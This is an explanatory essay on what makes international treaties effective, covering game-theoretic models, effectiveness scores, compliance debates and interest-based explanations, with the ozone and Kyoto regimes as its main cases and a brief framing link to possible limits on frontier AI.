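# Why some international environmental and security treaties succeed, and what the explanations imply for frontier AI

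## What it means for a treaty to succeed

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman put the number of treaties at more than 250,000, covering subjects such as tariffs, fishing, weapons and pollution. Some have changed what states do. Since 1987, for example, governments have ended almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Other treaties have done little to reduce the problem they addressed. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have spent decades trying to explain the difference. Their explanations now bear on whether states could agree to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and then keep to the limits.

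*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) points out that because states are sovereign, treaties are voluntary in two ways. No state has to negotiate, sign or ratify one, and nobody can reliably force a state that has ratified to comply. The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a government, but no institution has the power to enforce compliance for the common good. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to join and comply without outside compulsion.

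### Public goods and two games

Many treaties are meant to provide a public good, which is a benefit, such as an intact ozone layer, that all states receive whether or not they helped provide it. This tempts states to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves.

Suppose, for example, that states A and B share the same air. A state that cuts emissions loses 3 units, and each of the two states gains 2 units from the cleaner air. If both cut, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. If only A cuts, A ends at −1 and B gains 2 without cutting. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

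| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets one unit more by not cutting, and the same is true for B. So neither cuts, and both get 0 when they could each have had 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Adding states increases the total loss when none of them cut, but not what each gains by defecting. If ten states on the same terms all cut, each would get 17 units (ten cuts worth 2 each, less the cost of 3), but any one of them would still gain a unit by not cutting.

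*The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) describes a version of this game that experimenters have run with real money. Each subject receives a small sum, such as five dollars, and may keep it or pay some of it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally, so that each dollar paid in makes the group richer but the contributor poorer. Subjects who followed only their material self-interest would contribute nothing. In one-off trials they put in 40 to 60 per cent of their money. In repeated trials they start at around 50 per cent, typically fall to 15 or 20 per cent after five rounds, and never get close to zero. People therefore free ride less than the table predicts, although they do so more as they gain practice. It is unclear how far these results apply to governments with billions at stake.

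In a coordination game each party wants to cooperate provided that enough others do. Suppose A and B are considering a common technical standard for ships, which is worth having only if both adopt it:

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A does not adopt** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this coordination game, A's best choice depends on B's. The outcome is stable if both adopt or if neither does. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A treaty only has to move everyone from the worse equilibrium to the better one, after which nobody wants to leave. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the only equilibrium is the bad outcome, so every signatory still has a reason to defect after signing.

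Barrett classes ozone protection, migratory tuna, biodiversity and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas. He grants that many international problems are coordination problems, but some scholars hold that most are, which would make cooperation a fairly modest challenge. Barrett adds that the two games can mix. If members restrict trade with outsiders, joining becomes worthwhile once enough others have joined, even though the underlying pollution problem is still a prisoner's dilemma.

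### Four meanings of success

People who call a treaty successful may have any of four things in mind, and these come apart in practice.

Participation, meaning which states join, is easy to count but also easy to overrate as a measure of success. Barrett argues that when states negotiate by consensus, every state with a stake may sign and free riding may continue among them, because they have agreed to terms under which each provides too little.

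Members comply with a treaty when they do what they promised, but the treaty can still fail. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept fully within the quotas its commission set. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

Change in behaviour is the difference between what states do under the treaty and what they would have done without it. A recession or a cheaper technology can also cut emissions, so a fall in emissions after a treaty is signed is weak evidence that the treaty caused it.

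Success can also mean that the underlying problem improves, for example that whale numbers rise or the ozone layer thickens. States can change their behaviour a good deal without achieving this if the harm was building up long before they acted, or if non-members expand the harmful activity as members cut back.

The ozone regime does well on all four. (A regime, in political science, is a treaty together with the rules and bodies that grow up around it.) Its main dates are these:

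- **1985, Vienna.** States adopted a framework convention that committed them to research and cooperation, without any schedule of cuts.
- **1987, Montreal.** The Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in production and consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigeration, aerosols and foams, and a freeze on three halons.
- **1990, London.** The parties turned the partial cut in CFCs into a full phase-out and agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for it.
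- **2016, Kigali.** The parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many uses and which warm the climate. The amendment came into force in 2019 and will reduce their production and consumption by 80 to 85 per cent by 2045.

*More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) reports that every state has ratified the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, that the parties have phased out more than 99 per cent of production of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and that the ozone layer is on a path to recovery. Compliance has lapsed seriously at least once. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by roughly a quarter since 2012. Investigators traced the unexpected emissions to illegal production and use in China's foam industry, and most of them had stopped by 2019–2020, after a nationwide enforcement effort.

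The usual contrast is the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In Barrett's view, its negotiators focused on emission limits and gave little thought to participation and enforcement.

### A score between zero and one

Anyone who wants to compare treaties needs a measure that separates a treaty's effect from everything else going on. Researchers in Oslo and Potsdam built one from three quantities: the actual performance under the regime (AP), the outcome that states would have reached with no regime (NR), and the collective optimum (CO), the best outcome available to the states as a group. Helm and Sprinz combined them in a single fraction:

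$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{AP - NR}{CO - NR}$$

The score is the improvement that the regime delivered divided by the improvement that was possible. A score of 0 means that the treaty changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that states did as well as they could.

In a hypothetical example, the states around a shared sea sign a treaty to limit a pollutant. Without the treaty they would emit 100 thousand tonnes a year, and with it they emit 70 thousand. The combined cost of damage and clean-up is lowest at 40 thousand. The treaty's score is the share of the optimal reduction it achieved, which is (70 − 100) / (40 − 100), or 0.5. If the treaty capped emissions at 75 thousand tonnes, the parties complied fully but achieved only half of the optimal reduction. If a cheaper process was already spreading and would have cut emissions to 80 thousand tonnes without the treaty, the score drops to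 (70 − 80) / (40 − 80), or 0.25, even though emissions and compliance are unchanged.

The example also shows the score's weakness, which is that nobody can observe NR. Helm and Sprinz, who applied the score to acid rain in Europe, had specialists estimate what each country would have emitted by a target year with no regime. They estimated the optimum from abatement costs and from damage costs that they had to infer. They did not use the treaty's own targets as the optimum because governments write those targets and could get a perfect score by setting easy ones.

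Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, raised several objections to the score. In theory, its baseline, NR, is a Nash equilibrium, and some games have more than one. He also thought that this baseline assumed no coordination at all, which would make the regime look more effective than it was. The "optimum" is contested, and the score leaves out side effects and what governments learn along the way. Hovi and colleagues concede the first point and part of the rest. They reply that the experts in the European study knew how much cooperation already existed, and that a biased baseline does limited harm if the bias is about the same in every case, because regimes can still be compared. That reply seems right for ranking treaties, or for comparing one treaty before and after a change in its rules, but it does not justify trusting a single score of 0.5 on its own.

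### What a good compliance record proves

It is much easier to check whether states comply with a treaty than to establish what they would have done without it, and the record of compliance looks excellent. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes, who are sympathetic to this view, observe that nobody seems to have supplied evidence for it, and doubt that anyone could. It is unclear, for example, how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

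Their working assumption is that states generally tend to comply with treaties, and they give three reasons for it. Governments do not have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation. Bureaucracies follow rules by habit, and an official who proposes an outright violation must work hard to persuade others. Above all, states consent to treaties after long bargaining within and between governments, which fits the text to their interests and sometimes changes how they see those interests. On this view, most breaches come from vague wording, weak administrative capacity or events outside a government's control. They therefore favour better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and transparency over sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

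Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of the compliance record but disputed the inference drawn from it. They used the analogy of a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She doesn't consider that the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

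States choose treaties they expect to be able to comply with, so compliance alone does not show that a treaty has succeeded. The depth of cooperation matters more, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If most treaties are shallow, a state gains almost nothing by cheating, and we should expect high compliance even with little enforcement.

Downs and colleagues also modelled why deeper treaties should need stronger enforcement. In their model, two states would each set tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. They agree to cut them, and punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for some number of periods. As the agreed cut deepens, the immediate gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even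 permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the finding that deeper cuts need more punishment depends on them much less.

The two camps are closer than they sound, since Chayes and Chayes already say that a state need not enter a treaty against its interests, which is half of the selection argument. They disagree about the prospects for more demanding treaties. Downs and colleagues see very little evidence that states can make deeper commitments without better enforcement. But if Chayes and Chayes are right that negotiation changes states' interests, a government may no longer see a deep commitment as much of a sacrifice by the time it signs. Both camps expect high compliance, so compliance rates can't show which is right. Treaties can also have a real effect even when selection occurs. *The Constraining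 Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can screen for states that were already willing and still constrain them afterwards.

### How often treaties work

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest quantitative study of treaties' effects. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only about 82 reported their results fully enough to be pooled statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with a co-author.

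Trade and finance treaties showed consistent effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect. A few results were the opposite of what the treaties intended. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature linked to better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better.

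Taken at face value, the enforcement result supports Downs and colleagues, and the transparency result counts against a remedy that Chayes and Chayes prefer. But this evidence has several limitations. The finding of "no significant effect" partly reflects limited research, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the bilateral arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. An average over a whole field can hide a success as large as the ozone regime. States also do not join treaties, or accept sanctions in them, at random, which makes the effects of either harder to isolate.

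That last problem also affects the trade result. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) re-ran 94 statistical models from sixteen studies and found that membership of the world trade regime had a "significant" effect on 34 per cent of outcomes with little or no theoretical connection to it. Countries that join differ from those that stay out in ways the data do not capture. Lower child labour and easier migration under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade are among the largest benefits in the 2022 review. These benefits may be real, but they are not closely related to the purpose of a tariff agreement.

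*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles et al., 2002) compared fourteen regimes through detailed case studies. Specialists scored each regime on how much it improved on what would have happened without it and on how close it came to the optimum, using scales that rank cases without measuring the gaps between them. The effective group included the ozone regime, the end of dumping in the North Sea, the rules on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea, and the management of Pacific tuna. Control of pollution from land around the North Sea had mixed results. Overall, the regimes did better than the book's model predicted, a more positive finding than Hoffman's.

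Their central distinction is between benign problems, where the arrangement of states' interests and power makes a solution easier, and malign ones, where it makes a solution harder. *Regime Effectiveness* (2015) rates the climate regime's effectiveness as exceedingly low and attributes this mainly to how malign the problem is. These labels help explain a treaty's outcome only if analysts can assign them before they know that outcome. Fourteen cases are also too few to separate the effect of problem type from the effects of everything else that varied between them, and every score depends on a specialist's judgment of what would have happened without the regime.

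## The cost of cutting back and vulnerability to the harm

Calling a problem malign describes the whole group of states that face it, but states facing the same problem often want different things. In the talks before the Montreal Protocol, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the European Community proposed a freeze. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, two political scientists, tried to predict such differences from two quantities that an analyst can estimate while talks are still going on. One is abatement cost, which is what a state gives up by cutting the harmful activity. The other is vulnerability, which is how much a state expects to suffer if the activity continues. They set out the theory in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994). Rating each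 state high or low on both quantities gives four types:

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low abatement cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High abatement cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

A pusher is a country that suffers badly from the harm and can cut back cheaply, so it should push hardest for strict rules. A dragger suffers little and would pay a lot to cut back, so it should resist them most. Two types fall in between. An intermediate suffers badly but would find cutting back expensive, while a bystander could cut back cheaply but suffers little. The theory does not predict which of these two would favor strict rules more.

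States can change type. Cheaper technology can turn an intermediate into a pusher, and new information can change how vulnerable a government thinks its country is. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002), a later summary, gives the example of China, which should favour emission cuts much more strongly if it comes to see rising seas as a serious threat to its low-lying coast.

### How they measured cost and vulnerability

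Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expressed abatement cost as a share of national income, so that it reflects a country's effort rather than the size of its economy. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates to gauge vulnerability, because a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes the disease. This measure is rough because skin cancer has other causes, which they could not separate out with so few countries, and they had no mid-1970s figures for Austria or the Netherlands. They considered only what governments knew in the early 1980s, which seems right for a theory about negotiating positions.

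For acid rain, they used maps of critical loads, meaning the most acid that an ecosystem can absorb without lasting damage. The maps dated from 1991, six years after the treaty they were studying. The 1994 article calls this a second-best choice and defends it by arguing that cuts during the 1980s had done little for the ecosystems. They took estimates of what each country would pay to cut sulphur dioxide from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria. They left out very small countries, as well as Canada, Turkey and the United States, which the European monitoring programme did not cover well enough.

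Both tests sort countries relative to one another, using an average or some other threshold, so "high cost" means higher than other countries' costs in the same negotiation. It does not mean that the costs exceed the benefits, a distinction that matters for the United States.

### Ozone and acid rain

The authors concluded that the ozone negotiations largely matched their predictions. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted draft limits on CFCs in 1983, four years before the Montreal Protocol. Canada and New Zealand later backed strict controls, while Britain, France and Italy urged everyone to wait and learn more. Britain had a reason to resist because it earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports.

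West Germany and the United States fit the predictions poorly. The measures classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the talks. The paper attributes this to chemical firms developing replacements, which had made giving up CFCs cheaper. For West Germany, it cites the American negotiator Richard Benedick, who wrote that the government announced an early phase-out after concluding that alternatives were close to commercial use in nearly all applications. But Benedick was explaining Germany's position in 1990, and the shift had happened by 1987. The explanation is plausible, but anyone can explain away a failed prediction by assuming that costs fell. It would be more convincing if supported by cost estimates made before the two governments changed their positions.

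The theory did less well when tested on acid rain. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European states agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from their 1980 level, a figure negotiators chose for political rather than ecological reasons. The theory explained the pushers well, but states of the other three types mostly did little about sulphur during the 1980s and early 1990s, so the distinctions between those types predicted almost nothing.

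West Germany and Britain show what the categories leave out. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests were damaged. Vulnerability can change a government's position quickly, but only once the government knows about it. In Britain, the environment department was willing to sign the Helsinki Protocol, but Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it. Britain also objected to 1980 as the base year, because it would have met the target easily with a base year in the early 1970s. A country's abatement cost therefore depends partly on how negotiators write the treaty.

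Vulnerability may matter less than cost. In *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, Sprinz (1992) tested several explanations of European positions on acid rain. Support for strict rules was more closely associated with the cost of regulation and access to clean-up technology than with exposure to foreign pollution. He called these findings preliminary. He also reported Sætevik's study of the North Sea, in which a country's position depended less on its ecological vulnerability than on whether it sent its neighbours more pollution than it received.

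Some critics have suggested dropping vulnerability from the theory. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reply that it would then be hard to explain why any country accepts costly measures. That is a fair reason to keep vulnerability, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between countries vulnerability explains. They also found that in both negotiations, countries that hoped to sell clean-up technology favoured stricter rules, an influence that neither vulnerability nor the cost of cutting back captures.

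### The United States on ozone and on climate

Sunstein instead asks whether a treaty's benefits to one state exceed its costs to that state. For ozone he uses an estimate the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time, and for the Kyoto Protocol he works from calculations by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for ozone and 1990 prices for climate.

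| | Ozone, all parties comply | Ozone, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to the US** | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| **Costs to the US** | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| **Net benefit** | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Nearly all the benefits of protecting the ozone layer are avoided illness and death. Without controls, officials expected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths and 25 million cataract cases by 2165. With a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, they expected about 200,000 such deaths and two million such cases.

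If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. By 2050 the ozone layer would have shrunk by 15.7 per cent without controls, by 10.4 per cent if only the United States cut back, and by 1.9 per cent under the treaty. By 2100 the loss would have been almost as large with American cuts alone (49 per cent) as without controls (50 per cent), because other countries' emissions were growing. Under the treaty it would have been 1.2 per cent.

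Benefits that arrive over such a long period depend heavily on the discount rate, the annual rate at which an economist marks down future gains. At a rate of $r$, a benefit of $B$ that arrives in $t$ years counts today as

$$\frac{B}{(1+r)^t}$$

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a benefit of $100 in a hundred years is worth about $14 now. At 5 per cent it is worth 76 cents. Sunstein, drawing on an article by the economist Stephen DeCanio (2003), grants that the fairly low rate behind the ozone figures suggests some altruism towards future generations, although only of Americans. The table therefore does not measure self-interest in the narrowest sense. The benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the costs. They would still exceed the costs if the rate rose from 2 to 5 per cent, which divides a benefit a century away by 18, but not at every rate that an economist might defend.

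The Kyoto columns are even less certain. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost at $91 billion if all countries could trade emission permits, $325 billion if only the industrialised countries with targets could, and $852 billion with no effective trading. Sunstein uses the middle figure, which Nordhaus and Boyer considered the most likely. The benefit is small because they expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. It set no limits for developing countries, and the industrialised countries' targets were slightly below their 1990 emissions. The zero for acting alone is Sunstein's rough assumption. Still, even the lowest cost estimate is more than seven times the estimated benefit.

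In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan object to the benefit figures. Orszag was then director of the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on costs, and Dinan advised the office on climate. They note that the underlying model treated catastrophe as a single probability of losing a quarter of the world's income, then divided the expected loss among countries. This turns a small chance of an enormous loss into a modest, certain one. A government that saw emission cuts as insurance would value them more highly. This is a strong objection to using the table to decide what the United States should have done, but a weaker one to Sunstein's argument, which depends on what officials believed when they decided.

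The table also suggests another reason why the 1994 classification was wrong about the United States on ozone. Even if American costs were high compared with other countries' costs, the treaty's expected benefits were 170 times the American costs, so the United States had a strong reason to push for it.

Sunstein's best evidence is that the United States and Britain swapped sides. Britain led the public opposition to limits on CFCs and later became a leading supporter of limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. If Americans or Britons simply cared more about the environment, each country should have taken the same side both times.

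He also argues that many of the states that embraced Kyoto had promised very little. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, but economic collapse had already brought them down to 70 per cent of that level. Germany accepted an 8 per cent cut when its emissions had already fallen by 10 per cent after reunification with the failing East German economy. As with Britain and sulphur, the choice of base year determined which states would have to pay for further cuts. The German example is weaker than it looks, though, because Sunstein's own table of European targets gives Germany a cut of 21 per cent, and by 2003 it had cut its emissions by 18.2 per cent.

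### When acting alone pays

In the earlier example of the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cut emissions paid 3 units, and both states gained 2 from the cleaner air. Suppose that the cost of cutting is only 1:

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A does not cut** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now A gets one unit more by cutting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Cutting is in each state's own interest, so a treaty has nothing to enforce. A still cares what B does, because A gets 3 if both cut and only 1 if it cuts alone.

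The American position on ozone looked much like this. If no other country cut, cutting was still worth $1,352 billion more to the United States than doing nothing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have been a loss. The EPA's figures do not cover the case in which every other country cuts and the United States does not. But free riding in that case would have left the United States better off only if its own cuts would have added less than $21 billion in benefits, under 1 per cent of the treaty's total benefit to the country.

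Sunstein concludes that protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma, but Barrett classes it as one. Both can be partly right, because the answer depends on the state and on the depth of the cut. The skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people. Many developing countries therefore had less to gain from limiting CFCs, and they wanted payment before they would do so. Even a state that would halve its emissions alone will stop once a further cut would cost it more than it gains, although that cut would benefit other states.

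According to Sunstein, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many states cut CFC emissions before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and by more than it required. One would expect this if cutting emissions was in each state's own interest. But Sunstein adds that these states may have acted because the treaty was coming, or because the negotiations taught them about the danger and the cost of substitutes. Cuts that states would have made anyway belong in the no-regime baseline, so they don't count as an effect of the treaty.

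An agreement was still useful to the United States, because other countries' cuts nearly tripled its expected benefits. Some of those countries were probably willing to make large cuts only if others did the same.

### Whether governments calculate

A treaty can serve a state's interests without that being why the state joined, but there is direct evidence that American interests were part of the reason the United States joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strict controls and the EPA favoured them. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even on industry's estimates, and one senior participant called it "a major break". But the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, after worried consumers had cut their purchases of spray cans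 by more than half, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action before the study settled the argument. The study therefore seems to have ended a dispute within the administration, but it did not create American support for controls.

The evidence is much thinner for Kyoto. *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) draws on Magraw's time as a US official from 1992 to 2001. He denies that any commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role. Agencies with different mandates bargained over the American position, and the Clean Air Act barred the EPA from basing its decisions on such analysis. Magraw attributes the US rejection of the protocol to a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's dislike of multilateral agreements and ties to the oil industry, and bitter partisanship. The quotation in his title is President Bush's reported answer when one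 of Magraw's staff asked why he would not sign the protocol.

Cost underlies some of these causes. Ties to the oil industry matter because the industry expected to pay for emission limits. The Senate's record is harder to explain by cost. Magraw notes that it had not approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even though the security establishment, industry, environmental groups and Presidents Clinton and Bush all supported it. The Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, because neither president submitted it. Its unanimous vote in 1997, before the treaty was finished, was for a resolution against any agreement that would harm the US economy or exempt developing countries.

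Sunstein claims that senators sensed intuitively that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little, not that they read cost-benefit tables. This is a more modest claim than Magraw makes it sound. It is easier to believe than the stronger claim but harder to test, since almost any refusal to join a treaty is consistent with such a feeling.

### Who tells a government what its interests are

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) raised a different difficulty: governments may not know their interests until experts explain them. He studied the role of an "epistemic community" in the ozone negotiations, meaning a network of specialists in different countries who share a view of what causes a problem and which policies would control it. If such a network persuades a government that its country is vulnerable, the expected damage cannot fully explain what the government does, because someone had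 to estimate that damage and get officials to accept the estimate.

The history of ozone gives this argument some support. Nobody had reason to fear CFCs before 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina described how these compounds could destroy ozone. In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. NASA and the World Meteorological Organization followed with an assessment in 1986, and Sunstein credits such work with helping to bring about the Montreal Protocol.

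Sprinz and Vaahtoranta argue that scientific understanding alone cannot explain why states respond so differently, though they accept that governments respond more to risks they have noticed. British and American officials could read the same papers on ozone, but British leaders dismissed the evidence as scaremongering while Americans acted on it. The two countries' different economic stakes help explain why.

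Once vulnerability is defined by what a government believes, analysts need evidence of that belief other than the position the government took. Otherwise they will infer from a government's support for the treaty that it felt threatened, and then use the threat to explain its support. Skin cancer rates avoid this problem because they do not depend on any government's opinion, but they cannot show when a government changed its mind.

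### Tests on climate positions

Ian Rowlands (1995) tested the theory on a new problem, climate change. He scored 24 countries' vulnerability from the expected effects of sea-level rise and damage to farming, and their abatement costs from earlier studies, projected energy needs and the scope for switching fuels. He then predicted whether each country would promote an agreement, resist it or stay passive. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that 11 of the 24 behaved as predicted, and that Rowlands thought the theory might still be helpful. This is a weak result, because someone guessing at random among three equally likely answers would get eight right on average, and 11 or more about one time in seven.

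Kawashima (1997) found more support for this explanation in interviews with experts about how five industrialised countries arrived at their policies on carbon dioxide. She classed the Netherlands and Germany as leaders, Britain and Japan as followers, and the United States as the laggard. Interviewees from every country except the United States expressed concern about ecological damage, while the Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions. But interviewees from the Netherlands, Germany and Japan also gave much of the credit to political leaders who pushed for cuts regardless of cost or ecological damage. Pressure within the European Union influenced Britain's policy, and Japan wanted a more active international role.

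Later estimates of climate damage fit the broad pattern. The table in Orszag and Dinan gives the expected loss from 2.5 °C of warming as 2.83 per cent of GDP for Europe, 0.45 per cent for the United States and 0.22 per cent for China. Russia would gain slightly. India stands to lose most, at 4.93 per cent, yet refused to accept a target under Kyoto. The theory can accommodate India as an intermediate, because its average income was $820 a year and limits on energy use would have been a heavy burden.

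A single national figure for abatement cost may also be too crude, because it hides differences between industries. Genovese (2019), in *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, argues that the cost of cutting emissions shapes an industry's position mainly when it is exposed to international trade. A heavily polluting firm that competes with foreign firms has more trouble absorbing the cost of regulation than one that sells at home. Clean firms in trading industries may even gain, because they can adjust more easily than their rivals.

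Genovese analysed eight years of statements by business associations at the UN climate negotiations with a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Among high-emission industries, those that depended on trade made vaguer statements than those that did not. She treats this vagueness as a sign of opposition, which is reasonable, though the evidence is indirect. She also examined governments' official reports to the UN from 2001 to 2011 and found that governments were less supportive of climate cooperation where high-emission industries were open to trade.

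In two of her examples, industries took the opposite position from the one their emissions alone would suggest. Serbia's power industry pollutes heavily but exports little, and it supported international rules on emissions. Indonesia's forestry industry is relatively clean, but its association of companies worried about foreign competitors and delayed decisions on liability for deforestation.

The trade result also suggests that a state's abatement cost depends on which other states join. An exporter loses less by following rules that its foreign competitors must follow too. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, however, treat this cost as a fixed property of the state.

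### From negotiating to complying

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta later extended their theory to what states do after the talks end. They assume that a state keeps its type, and that the same two quantities continue to affect it whether or not it signs:

| Type of state | Expected compliance if it signs | Expected compliance if it does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Pusher** | Full, or more than required | Medium to full |
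| **Intermediate** | Medium | Low |
| **Bystander** | Medium | Low |
| **Dragger** | None to low | None |

On this view, a pusher outside a treaty may do more than a dragger inside it. A pusher may refuse to sign because its voters think the terms are too weak. A dragger may sign to get money from other states or to influence the next round of talks, without intending to change much.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offered these as hypotheses and did not test them. In Kyoto's early years, signing was a poor guide to behaviour. By 2003 emissions had risen 24 per cent from 1990 levels in Canada, which had ratified and promised a 6 per cent cut, and 13 per cent in the United States, which had not ratified. States had until 2008–2012 to meet their targets, so Canada was not yet in breach. The largest reductions came from economic decline in Eastern Europe. Calling Canada a dragger because of this record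 would be circular, so a test would need its cost and vulnerability scores from before it ratified.

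## When an agreement enforces itself

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta use a state's own costs and vulnerability to predict what it will want, but they say little about how one state's choice affects the others. A government deciding whether to join a treaty has to consider what the members would do if it stayed out. If they would keep cutting emissions anyway, it would get cleaner air without joining. If they would give up, staying out could leave it worse off than joining. Economists have modeled this decision since the early 1990s, and their best-known result is that treaties tend to attract the most members when they achieve the least.

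### Ten states and one treaty

The models use a stability test that economists first applied to cartels of firms. An agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. A group of signatories that meets both conditions is called a stable coalition.

Suppose each of *n* identical states can abate (cut its emissions) or not. Abating costs a state *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of *b*. Assume *b* is less than *c*, so no state abates alone. Assume also that *nb* is greater than *c*, so every state is better off if all abate than if none do. This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with more players.

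Now let any state sign a treaty whose members decide together whether to abate. If *k* states have signed and all of them abate, each gains *kb* and pays *c*. They will therefore abate only if

$$kb \ge c$$

The stable coalition is the smallest *k* that satisfies this condition. If one member left, the rest would be too few to gain from abating, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose the treaty's benefits. In any larger coalition, the others would keep abating if one member left, so that member would save *c* and lose only *b*. Outsiders stay out for the same reason.

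With ten states and a cost of 6.5, the results depend on the benefit as follows:

| | b = 3 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **States that sign** | 3 | 7 |
| **Payoff to each signatory** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Payoff to each outsider** | 9 | 7 |
| **Total welfare with the treaty** | 70.5 | 24.5 |
| **Total welfare if all ten abate** | 235 | 35 |

When *b* is 3, each of the three signatories gains 9 at a cost of 6.5, for a net gain of 2.5. If one left, the other two would gain only 6 each by continuing, which is less than the cost, so they would stop and everyone would get 0. A fourth state would net 5.5 by joining, but it gets 9 by staying out.

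When *b* is 1, abatement is worth its cost only if at least seven states do it, so seven sign. This treaty has more than twice as many members as the other but adds only about a third as much welfare. Members can deter a state from leaving only by threatening to stop abating, and they would carry out that threat only if abatement was barely worth its cost to begin with. When abatement is worth a lot, a small group will abate whatever other states do, so the others can rely on that group without joining.

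The Oslo-Potsdam score ranks these two treaties in the opposite order, with 0.7 for the seven-state treaty and 0.3 for the three-state treaty, because it measures the share of the possible improvement that a treaty delivers. A treaty with few members on a serious problem can therefore score lower than a treaty with many members on a minor problem and still do more good.

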